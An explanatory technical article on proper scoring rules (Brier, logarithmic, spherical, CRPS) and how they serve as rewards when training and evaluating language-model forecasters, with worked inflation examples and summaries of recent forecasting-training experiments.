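# Proper scoring of multi-outcome, numeric and distributional forecasts from language models

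## What a proper score is and how a language model is scored

A probabilistic forecast states how likely each possible outcome is. A scoring rule takes the forecast and the eventual outcome and returns a number, which people use to rank forecasters, to pay them, or to train a forecasting system. Two of the most common rules are Brier's, from 1950, and the logarithmic score, which goes back at least to Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory from a result by McCarthy in 1956 through Savage's work on subjective probability in 1971, with early uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. The main modern account is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), which became a journal article in 2007.

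Researchers began applying this theory to language models long after it was developed. A model can read news about an open question, reason in text and write down a forecast. Once the question resolves, a score can grade that forecast or provide the model's training reward. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards to maximise, but many other authors write them as penalties to minimise. The formulas below use penalties, so a lower score is better and the reward is the negative of the score.

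### Kinds of outcome, and three ways to describe a number

Questions about next month's annual inflation rate can have different kinds of outcome. "Will it be above 3.2%?" is a yes-or-no question. "Which of food, energy and housing will add most to it?" has named outcomes with no order. Bands such as "below 2.5%", "2.5 to 3.0%", "3.0 to 3.5%" and "above 3.5%" are ordered, so a forecast can miss narrowly or badly. The rate itself is a numeric outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats event questions and numeric questions as the same task of reporting a distribution for an unobserved outcome, given the information available beforehand.

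Suppose a forecaster believes that the rate follows a normal distribution with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.4. Any one of three functions fully describes that belief.

The *probability density* is the height of the bell curve:

f(x) = exp(−(x − 3.0)² / (2 × 0.4²)) / (0.4 × √(2π))

The density is about 1.00 at 3.0 and 0.14 at 3.8. A density is a probability per unit of the outcome, here per percentage point, so multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval approximates the probability of that interval. The chance of a rate between 2.95 and 3.05 is roughly 1.00 × 0.1, or 10%. Densities can exceed 1. For example, halving the standard deviation would double the peak to about 2.

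The *cumulative distribution* F(x) is the probability of a result at or below x. Here F(3.0) = 0.50 and F(3.2) = 0.69, so the probability of a result above 3.2% is 0.31. The answer to any yes-or-no question about a threshold comes from one point on this curve. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes one such question in its data, whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4.0% over the year. Under the belief above, the probability is 0.006.

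A *quantile* reverses this by mapping a probability to a value. The 10% quantile is 2.49, the 50% quantile (the median) is 3.0 and the 90% quantile is 3.51. The range from 2.49 to 3.51 therefore holds 80% of the probability.

### Proper and strictly proper

Write q for the forecaster's true probability of "yes", p for the probability it reports, and S(p, y) for the penalty when the outcome is y, with y = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster expects to pay

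q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The score is *proper* if the honest report p = q minimizes its expected value under q, whatever q is. It is *strictly proper* if p = q is the only report that does so. The same definitions hold for any kind of outcome, with a distribution in place of q.

For yes-or-no questions the Brier score is (p − y)². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

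The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The log score is −ln p after a yes and −ln(1 − p) after a no. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p works out to

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty has its only minimum at p = q. The log score is also strictly proper.

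Rewarding a forecaster with the probability it gave to what happened, or equivalently penalizing it by 1 minus that probability, is improper. The expected penalty is q + p(1 − 2q), a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. With q = 0.31 the line slopes upward and the best report is 0. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that for any yes-or-no event the best report is 1 if q is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. It also notes that the absolute error |p − y| is improper, as expected, since it is the same penalty for a yes-or-no question.

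The table gives expected penalties for a forecaster who believes 0.31.

| Report | Brier | Log | 1 minus the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.31 | **0.214** | **0.619** | 0.428 |
| 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.653 | 0.386 |
| 0.01 | 0.304 | 1.435 | 0.314 |
| 0 | 0.310 | infinite | **0.310** |

With more outcomes, the improper rule fails in the same way. The expected reward is the sum of qᵢpᵢ, an average of the true probabilities weighted by the reported ones, so it can't exceed the largest true probability. A forecaster who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects to earn 0.38 by reporting those probabilities and 0.5 by putting everything on the first outcome. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about densities. In the inflation example, reporting the honest bell curve gives an average density of 0.71 at the result, while reporting a flat block between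 2.9 and 3.1 gives 0.99.

Some scores fall between these cases because they are proper but not strictly proper. One example gives a penalty of 1 if the report falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. No report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, but others can tie with it. With a belief of 0.31, reports of 0.31 and 0.01 have the same expected penalty, so training a model on this score does not favor one over the other.

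The usual reward for training models to reason, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is closely related to that score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that it encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. They also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted a Brier penalty on that confidence from the reward. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0% with the usual reward), while the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

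The log score would not have worked in that sum. A model with a 30% chance of being right would expect to gain 0.30 from correctness and lose 0.61 to the log penalty, even if it reported its confidence honestly. It would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence, and score 0. A proper score encourages honest confidence in a given answer, but does not ensure that the model benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

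### Regret, and where it comes from

*Regret* is the expected penalty of a report minus the expected penalty of the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery call it the divergence of the score. For the Brier score the algebra above has already isolated it: the regret is (p − q)², the squared gap. For the log score, subtraction gives

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from information theory. The two can disagree sharply about how bad an error is. If the truth is 0.31, a report of 0.20 has a regret of 0.012 under Brier and 0.034 under log. Moving the report to 0.01 raises these to 0.090 and 0.815, and at 0 the Brier regret is still only 0.096 while the log regret is infinite.

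A forecaster that reports its true belief q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) under the Brier score and the entropy of q under the log score. Plotted against q, both penalties form curves that bend downward like an arch. If the forecaster reports p instead, its expected penalty is the height at q of the line tangent to the curve at p. The tangent never falls below the curve, so misreporting never lowers the expected penalty, and the regret is the vertical distance between the two at q. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under mild conditions, every proper score arises this way and every such curve yields one, which is why so many proper scores exist. If the curve has no straight segments, the score is strictly proper.

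When a language model looks things up before forecasting, "true probability" can mean the probability supported by all the available evidence or the probability supported by what the model found. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that searches a dated news archive before it reports. The paper separates the probability that the whole archive would support from the one that the retrieved articles support, and proves that expected regret is the sum of an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the retrieved articles support 0.31, but a full search would support 0.60 in half of such cases and 0.02 in the other half. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.29² = 0.084. If the model then reports 0.20, it adds a reporting gap of 0.11² = 0.012. A proper score penalises both gaps, but honestly reporting the probability that the retrieved articles support removes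 only the reporting gap.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

We can't measure regret in practice because nobody observes the true probability, but we can compare a record of forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. A common summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the forecasts into bins (usually ten), find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of yes outcomes, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For ranges, the matching check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside. Ranges stated at 80%, such as 2.49 to 3.51, should contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

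*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, and includes a simulation that shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a centre from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with that centre and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the centre. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always reported the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% ranges covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, so their coverage was nearly the same, but the ideal forecaster's ranges were 3.29 wide on average and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Proper scores reflect both calibration and sharpness,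 and the log score separated the two clearly, at 1.41 for the ideal forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological one.

For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent of the climatological forecaster is a model that always gives the base rate. Such a model can be well calibrated but is of little use.

### From text to reward

*Forecasting with RL*, a recipe that the company Thinking Machines publishes for its training service, shows how scoring works in practice. The prompt describes an event, such as a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, and one possible result. It also contains summaries of background material, the rule for deciding the answer, a closing time and an instruction to give a single number between 0 and 1. The model writes a response, called a *rollout*, and a program called a parser searches it for the number. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, which is calculated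 from that number and the outcome. Adding the 1 does not change which reports earn the highest reward.

On later questions kept out of training, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.250, and always answering with the training questions' base rate gives 0.229. The recipe's default model scored 0.200 at the start of training and 0.171 at the end.

Most experiments replay questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after a cutoff date. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live alternative that stores each rollout until the event happens and then computes the reward.

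When the parser finds no number in a model's answer, the designer has to choose a penalty. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gave such answers the worst possible Brier penalty, 1, during training, but 0.25 in evaluation, the same as a forecast of 50%. The log score has no worst value, so in the 2026 experiments Turtel and colleagues clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the penalty near 6.9, and gave invalid answers a penalty of 8. Clipping has a small theoretical drawback, because a model can't improve its score by distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Ye and colleagues note that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper.

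The reward changes the model through *policy-gradient training*. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the texts it might write for a given prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected reward, along the direction

average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(rollout),

where R is a rollout's reward, b is a baseline, π(rollout) is the probability of the whole text, and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises its logarithm fastest. In plain terms, the model writes several rollouts for the same question, and those that beat the baseline become likelier while the rest become less likely. The reasoning moves along with the number it led to, although only the number earns a score. A common baseline is the average reward of the group, and R − b is then the rollout's *advantage*.

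Take four rollouts on "above 3.2%?" under the Brier score.

| Report | Advantage if no | Advantage if yes | Average when 31% resolve yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.014 |
| 0.30 | +0.12 | −0.08 | **+0.058** |
| 0.50 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.022 |
| 0.70 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.094 |

After any single outcome, an extreme report scores best. The report nearest the true probability, 0.30, scores best only on average over many comparable questions, so outcome-based training is noisy even when the score is strictly proper.

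The averaging must also leave the score intact. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean preserves the expected direction of the update at fixed evidence, but that dividing by the standard deviation can change which report training favours. In the table, rewards vary less when the answer is no (standard deviation 0.18) than when it is yes (0.27), so the division gives the "no" cases more weight. With these values, their formula for large groups shows the favoured report falling from 0.31 to about 0.23.

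Experiments also link GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards to overconfidence. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of a standard GRPO model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which used a log-score reward, also reports strong overconfidence under GRPO and good calibration under two algorithms that don't include this step. Several later forecasting experiments subtract the mean but leave out the division.

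### The distribution written down and the distribution of answers

A model asked for its distribution of the inflation rate might write "normal, mean 3.0, standard deviation 0.4". Asking it for a single figure a hundred times and tabulating the replies may give a different distribution.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw one of two options with probabilities 70% and 30%. It gave the first option in all 200 separate calls, yet when asked to describe the distribution it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. Describing it was easy because the prompt had supplied the figures. Their survey experiment, with 100 opinion questions, was a harder test. Asking once for the distribution of public responses gave an error of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), while pooling answers given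 in the voices of many imagined respondents gave an error of 0.46. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency for most general-purpose models across nine tasks on human behaviour.

Part of the explanation is that the two distributions measure different things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model built to give the best response should concentrate on its best guess, so its probability of producing an answer will systematically exceed the probability that the answer is right. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds the same concentration in the probabilities a model assigns to its next word. These match the model's behaviour but put too much weight on one option, while the percentages the model writes out better capture the shape of a group's opinions.

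Written forecasts also vary from one rollout to the next, and this scatter is separate from uncertainty about inflation. The four reports in the table above average 0.40 with a variance of 0.050. Their mean Brier regret is the squared error of the average plus the variance, 0.008 + 0.050 = 0.058, so most of the regret comes from the scatter. Training on a strictly proper score pushes the scatter toward zero. At the optimum the model would write 0.31 in every rollout, though inflation would be as uncertain as before.

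## The case for asking only yes-or-no questions

Most researchers who have trained language models to forecast have asked them for a single probability of "yes". Turtel and colleagues (2025) began with 10,000 yes-or-no contracts from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, their 14-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.215 before training. After training, and with seven forecasts pooled, it scored 0.190. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

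Yes-or-no questions are easy to produce in bulk. In the forecasting recipe from Thinking Machines, 869 events become 5,232 questions, because some events have more than a hundred possible results and each result becomes its own question. A designer can also write many questions about a single published statistic, one for each threshold. But *Curating the Future*, a paper on training models to answer open-ended questions, describes good yes-or-no questions as scarce and skewed towards topics popular in prediction markets.

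Yes-or-no questions also have a definite end. "Will the two governments sign a treaty by 30 June?" has an answer by 30 June at the latest, while "On what date will they sign?" may never have one. The wording can still lead to errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) describes a question about whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by a given date. The rules counted only certain kinds of strike. A news summary misstated what had happened, and the model gave a probability of 100% when the market stood at 0.6%.

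Yes-or-no questions are also simple to score. A Brier penalty lies between 0 and 1 whether the question concerns inflation or shipping, so a designer can mix topics without converting between units. Turtel and colleagues add that this bound limits how much rewards vary, which makes it safer to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### A number as a stack of yes-or-no questions

The theoretical argument is that a numeric forecast already consists of yes-or-no forecasts, one per threshold. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, used this idea to build scores for numeric forecasts from scores for yes-or-no forecasts.

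Let F(t) be the reported probability of a result at or below t, and let 1(y ≤ t) equal 1 if the actual result y is at or below t and 0 otherwise. The Brier penalty at that threshold is (F(t) − 1(y ≤ t))². Asking about "above t" instead gives the same penalty, because the probability and the answer both flip. Adding up the penalties over closely spaced thresholds, each multiplied by the spacing, gives in the limit the continuous ranked probability score:

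CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1(y ≤ t))² dt.

In the earlier inflation example, the belief is a normal distribution with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.4, and the rate turns out to be 3.4%.

| Threshold | Reported chance of "above" | Answer | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.894 | yes | 0.011 |
| 2.7 | 0.773 | yes | 0.051 |
| 2.9 | 0.599 | yes | 0.161 |
| 3.1 | 0.401 | yes | 0.358 |
| 3.3 | 0.227 | yes | 0.598 |
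| 3.5 | 0.106 | no | 0.011 |
| 3.7 | 0.040 | no | 0.002 |
| 3.9 | 0.012 | no | 0.000 |

The penalties add up to 1.19, and multiplying by the spacing of 0.2 gives 0.24. The exact CRPS, from a formula for normal forecasts that Gneiting sets out, is 0.241 percentage points. (It also equals the forecast's average distance from the result minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast.)

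Strict properness carries over from the Brier score. If the forecaster believes Q and reports F, the regret at threshold t is (F(t) − Q(t))², so the total regret is ∫ (F(t) − Q(t))² dt, which is zero only if F and Q coincide. Matheson and Winkler's construction also works with other strictly proper yes-or-no scores, although they warn that the plain integral may not exist for the log score.

### Drawing one threshold at random

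A designer doesn't have to ask about every threshold. Suppose the model reports its whole distribution, and a computer then draws one threshold T from a density w and applies the Brier score there. The average penalty over possible draws is

∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1(y ≤ t))² dt.

This is a *threshold-weighted CRPS*, and the single Brier penalty is an unbiased estimate of it. The regret is the integral of w(t)(F(t) − Q(t))². Wherever w is positive, any gap between report and belief worsens the expected score, so the score is strictly proper as long as every threshold in the relevant range can come up. Matheson and Winkler noted that paying a forecaster based on the score at one random threshold has the same mathematical effect as paying based on the average score, but they preferred the average.

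In the inflation example, let the threshold T be equally likely to fall anywhere from 2% to 4%. If the rate is 3.4%, a draw of 3.3 gives a penalty of 0.598 and a draw of 3.9 gives almost none. The average penalty is 0.12. Multiplying it by 2, the width of the range in percentage points, gives the CRPS of 0.24. The standard deviation across draws is about 0.20, well above the average, so a single threshold is a noisy substitute for the CRPS. The range also leaves out the 1.2% of probability that the forecaster places below 2% or above 4%, so a model that treated 4.1% and 9% inflation as interchangeable would receive no penalty for it.

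The weights can emphasize the results that matter most. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses them to compare an AI weather model with a conventional high-resolution one on heavy rain. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, give a simple way to picture the effect. Putting all the weight on thresholds above 3.5% is equivalent to raising every forecast value and result below 3.5% to 3.5%, then computing the ordinary CRPS.

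The weights must not depend on the result. Allen and colleagues explain that scoring the inflation forecast only in months when the rate exceeded 3.5% is improper, because the best report would put all its probability above 3.5%, even for a forecaster who thinks the chance of that is 11%. Generating questions from later news articles carries a related risk, since a writer who knows that the rate was 3.4% may pick a threshold right next to it.

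### Mantic's experiment with event dates

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, combined a yes-or-no reward with a reported distribution to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It described the work in March 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The training set had about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", covering August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

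Before training began, research agents collected background on each question and stored it in a fixed prompt. For "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", this might include reports of a military buildup and statements by President Trump. The model then reasoned about when the event would next occur and used tools to describe a *mixture distribution* over dates. It chose the number of components and the shape and weight of each, using different components for different scenarios. A program added up the weighted components and calculated the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The model received a Brier reward for that single probability.

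Mantic sampled eight rollouts per question and used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. It chose the Brier score because training was more stable than with the log score. Rollouts almost always produced different probabilities, and so different rewards, which allowed Mantic to use small groups.

The test used unseen yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters that the platform Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's baseline score is a rescaled log score, 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the rate of "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3.

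Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. The trained model also made different errors from the others. In the best pool of five forecasts that Mantic found, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

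A version without the stored research and the mixture tools gained only 3 points and never reached the full system's starting score of 38.6. Mantic removed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the distribution over dates contributed. The research alone might account for most of the difference.

### What one threshold leaves out

Mantic's reward depends only on the date curve's value at the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 90 days away and the curve reaches 31% by then. The reward is the same whether the model puts all of it in the first week or spreads it evenly over the three months. Varying the deadline between questions doesn't fully solve this if the model sees the deadline before it reports, because the curve then needs to be right only at that point. Random thresholds work when the forecaster commits to a distribution before seeing the threshold.

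The same gap appears with inflation. The three bell curves below all give a 31% chance of a rate above 3.2%, so a yes-or-no question at that threshold gives them the same score whatever the rate turns out to be. The expected penalties are for a forecaster who believes the first curve.

| Reported distribution | Middle 80% of the forecast | Expected Brier at 3.2 | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
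| Mean 3.0, standard deviation 0.4 | 2.49 to 3.51 | 0.213 | **0.226** |
| Mean 3.1, standard deviation 0.2 | 2.84 to 3.36 | 0.213 | 0.253 |
| Mean 2.7, standard deviation 1.0 | 1.42 to 3.98 | 0.213 | 0.328 |

The answers to separate questions may also contradict each other. A model might give 31% to "above 3.2%" in one rollout and 35% to "above 3.4%" in another, which is impossible for a single distribution. Replacing both with 33% would lower the combined Brier penalty whatever the rate turned out to be. Thinking Machines' recipe has the same weakness with named outcomes. It splits a football match into separate questions about a Paris win, a Madrid win and a tie, without requiring the three probabilities to add up to 1.

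Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. *Curating the Future* reports that forecasting training made predictions more consistent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add to 100%. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and offers this as an observation he has not tested.

A yes-or-no answer also carries little information, at most one bit, and 0.89 bits when the chance of yes is 31%. Under the inflation belief, the rate to one decimal place carries about 4 bits, so recording only whether it is above 3.2% loses most of that information.

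Levy tested how much noisy yes-or-no outcomes slow learning. He used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the correct number. Another was trained on either 100, drawn with that chance, or 0, as if an event had resolved. A control copy was rewarded only for using the right format. The copy trained on correct numbers got about 75% of the original problems right, and the control got about 67.5%. The copy trained on random outcomes averaged 65% after 512 examples, so training on noisy outcomes was usually worse than rewarding format alone.

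When trained on the outcomes of real questions that had already resolved, Levy's models ended up answering 50% every time. Training on the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions worked much better, but it requires an actively traded market for every question and teaches the model to match the market's prices.

Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that these experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both removed that step, used far more questions, and improved their models by training on single outcomes. The noise seems to mean that training needs more data and compute, but is still possible. In the blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy compares the problem to next-word prediction, where a good prediction also sometimes scores badly because the next word is a typo. Lowering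 the learning rate during training lets the updates average out.

### Many thresholds on one distribution

Defenders of yes-or-no scoring can answer most of these objections by asking for one distribution and scoring it at many random thresholds. A cumulative distribution can't fall as the threshold rises, so the answers can't contradict each other. Every part of the range is tested to some extent, and one published inflation figure resolves all the questions. Averaging over ten independent thresholds cuts the standard deviation due to the threshold draw from 0.20 to about 0.06, though it doesn't remove the randomness of inflation itself. Using the same thresholds for every rollout in a group keeps a lucky draw from making one report look better than another.

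With enough thresholds, though, the reward becomes the weighted CRPS. A designer who knows the exact result can calculate that directly, without drawing thresholds. Thresholds remain useful when the full result isn't available. If an event has not happened by the deadline, its eventual date is unknown, but the answer to "has it happened yet?" is no for every day up to then. A designer could score the date curve on all of those days. If the event did happen, its date would answer the same questions.

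Mantic itself has moved beyond yes-or-no training. In March it said it was already training on numeric questions, such as economic indicators, and multiple-choice questions, such as election results. On 24 November, Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reported results from the numeric work. This time a different model, Inkling 2 Small, did its own research and submitted a full probability distribution, which Mantic graded with the log score.

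About 848,000 numeric questions had resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, off-topic questions and poor ones. Mantic then generated 45,000 more from the news, including one on how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report in the Persian Gulf. On 200 held-out numeric questions, the trained agent was roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one-fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic did not train a matching model on yes-or-no questions alone, so the experiment shows that numeric training works at this scale but not whether it works better than yes-or-no training.

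Scoring full distributions did not remove the noise either. In a simulation by Mantic, an overconfident forecast outscored the true distribution in 60% of 250 draws, although the true distribution scored much better on average. Mantic responded by mixing the log score on the actual outcome with the expected log score under a reference forecast from several leading models. This makes the reward less noisy but weakens the incentive for honest reporting, because the model's best report becomes a weighted average of its own belief and the reference forecast.

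## The case for scoring probabilities over a list of outcomes

A designer can ask for one report on a football match instead of asking about each result separately. The report gives probabilities, adding up to 1, for each side winning and for a tie, and is scored as a whole.

Adjusting separate answers equally so that they add up to 1 lowers their combined Brier penalty, whichever result occurs. For example, answers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 1.1, and taking a third of the excess off each lowers the penalty by 0.0033.

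Longer lists also make lucky guesses rarer. A blind guess among eight equally likely answers is right one time in eight. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards, because a model that reasons badly can still be right half the time and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

### Three scores on one forecast

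Take the question of which item will add most to next month's inflation: housing, energy, food or something else. A forecaster gives them 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Write p_y for the probability given to the outcome that happened, and Σp² for the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities, here 0.345. The three best-known strictly proper scores are:

Brier = (1 − p_y)² + the squares of the other probabilities = 1 − 2p_y + Σp²

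Log = −ln p_y

Spherical = 1 − p_y / √(Σp²)

| What happens | Probability given | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.693 | 0.149 |
| Energy | 0.25 | 0.845 | 1.386 | 0.574 |
| Food | 0.15 | 1.045 | 1.897 | 0.745 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 1.145 | 2.303 | 0.830 |
| Expected, if the forecaster believes the report | | 0.655 | 1.208 | 0.413 |

The Brier penalty runs from 0 to 2, the spherical penalty from 0 to 1, and the log penalty has no upper limit. With only two outcomes, this Brier score is twice the yes-or-no version. Some researchers divide the Brier score by the number of options. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, does this, and on its scale the first row would be 0.086. Dividing keeps the score proper but shrinks the penalties on long lists. A uniform forecast over four options scores 0.75 before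 dividing and 0.19 after, while one over twenty options scores 0.95 before and 0.05 after. Questions with many options then have little effect on an average over questions.

All three scores are strictly proper. If q is the list of true probabilities and p is the report, the expected Brier penalty is (1 − Σq²) + Σ(p − q)², and only the second part depends on p. The log regret is Σ q ln(q/p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. For the spherical score, p and q can be drawn as arrows from the origin. The expected penalty is 1 minus the length of q times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is lowest when the arrows point the same way. Because both lists add up to 1, this happens only when they are identical.

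The scores differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Suppose the forecast above gives the true probabilities. One report gives every outcome 0.25. Another gives "something else" zero and adds its 0.10 to housing.

| Report | Brier regret | Log regret | Spherical regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15, 0 | 0.020 | infinite | 0.010 |

### Should only the probability of what happened count?

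A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both give housing 0.50. The first puts the rest on energy, and the second spreads it evenly over all three alternatives. If housing happens, both get a log penalty of 0.693, because the log score is local. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the rest was spread. The first forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.500 and the second's is 0.333, while their spherical penalties are 0.293 and 0.134.

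With three or more outcomes, a local score is proper only if it is the log score, up to a positive multiple and constants that don't depend on the report. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this theorem to Bernardo in 1979.

The argument is short if the score is smooth. Let s(p) be the penalty when an outcome with reported probability p occurs, and let q be the probability the forecaster believes it has. The forecaster minimizes Σ q s(p) while keeping the reported probabilities summing to 1. At the best report, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another doesn't change the expected penalty to first order, so q s′(p) is the same for every outcome. If honest reporting is always best, then p = q, so q s′(q) is the same for every outcome, whatever the beliefs are. With three outcomes, we can fix the first probability, which fixes this shared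 value, and still vary the second by letting the third absorb the difference. So q s′(q) is a constant, −c, and the only functions with s′(q) = −c/q are −c ln q plus a constant. This step fails with two outcomes because fixing one probability fixes the other, which is also why every yes-or-no score is local.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) prefers local scores, which depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and suggests that it may seem unreasonable for anything else to matter. The Brier score is not local, and it can favor a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Suppose housing happens. A report of 0.50 on housing and 0.50 on energy has a Brier penalty of 0.500. A report of 0.45 on housing, with the rest spread evenly over the other three outcomes, has a penalty of only 0.403. The log score penalizes the first report less, at 0.693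 against 0.799 for the second.

The Brier score needs its non-local term, Σp², to be proper. This term depends only on the forecast, not on which outcome occurs, and it penalizes concentrating probability. Without it, the penalty would be 1 − 2p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and forecasters would do best by putting all their probability on the favorite. The log score doesn't need such a term because its penalty rises without limit as p_y approaches zero. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Selten's 1998 criticism that the log score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

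Statisticians have also loosened the definition. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes proper scores that depend on slightly more than the probability given to the actual outcome. Some of these scores work even when the reported numbers are all off by the same factor.

Locality is a reasonable demand when judges rank forecasters after the event. For training it matters less, since non-local scores also make honesty the best policy, and an infinite penalty in one rollout is a practical problem that somebody has to fix. (None of the three scores gives credit for a near miss among ordered bands.)

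### What a floor on probabilities does

The simplest fix is to set a floor on the probability. With a floor of 0.01, the penalty becomes −ln max(p, 0.01), which never exceeds 4.61. But this change alone makes the score improper.

Consider an outcome with true probability δ, and compare reporting δ with reporting zero and sharing δ among the other outcomes in proportion. Reporting zero raises the penalty from −ln δ to −ln 0.01 if the outcome happens, an expected loss of δ ln(δ/0.01). It also multiplies every other reported probability by 1/(1 − δ), an expected gain of −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). For small δ that gain is about δ(1 − δ/2). Zero is therefore the better report when

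ln(δ/0.01) < 1 − δ/2, approximately.

If we ignore the small term δ/2, the condition is δ < 0.01e, or 2.72%. The exact limit is 2.68%. In general, the limit is about e times the floor.

A forecaster who believes two outcomes have probabilities of 98% and 2% expects a penalty of 0.098 for reporting those probabilities and a lower penalty, 0.092, for reporting 100% and 0%. If the forecaster believes the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, 0.199 compared with 0.230 for reporting 100% and 0%.

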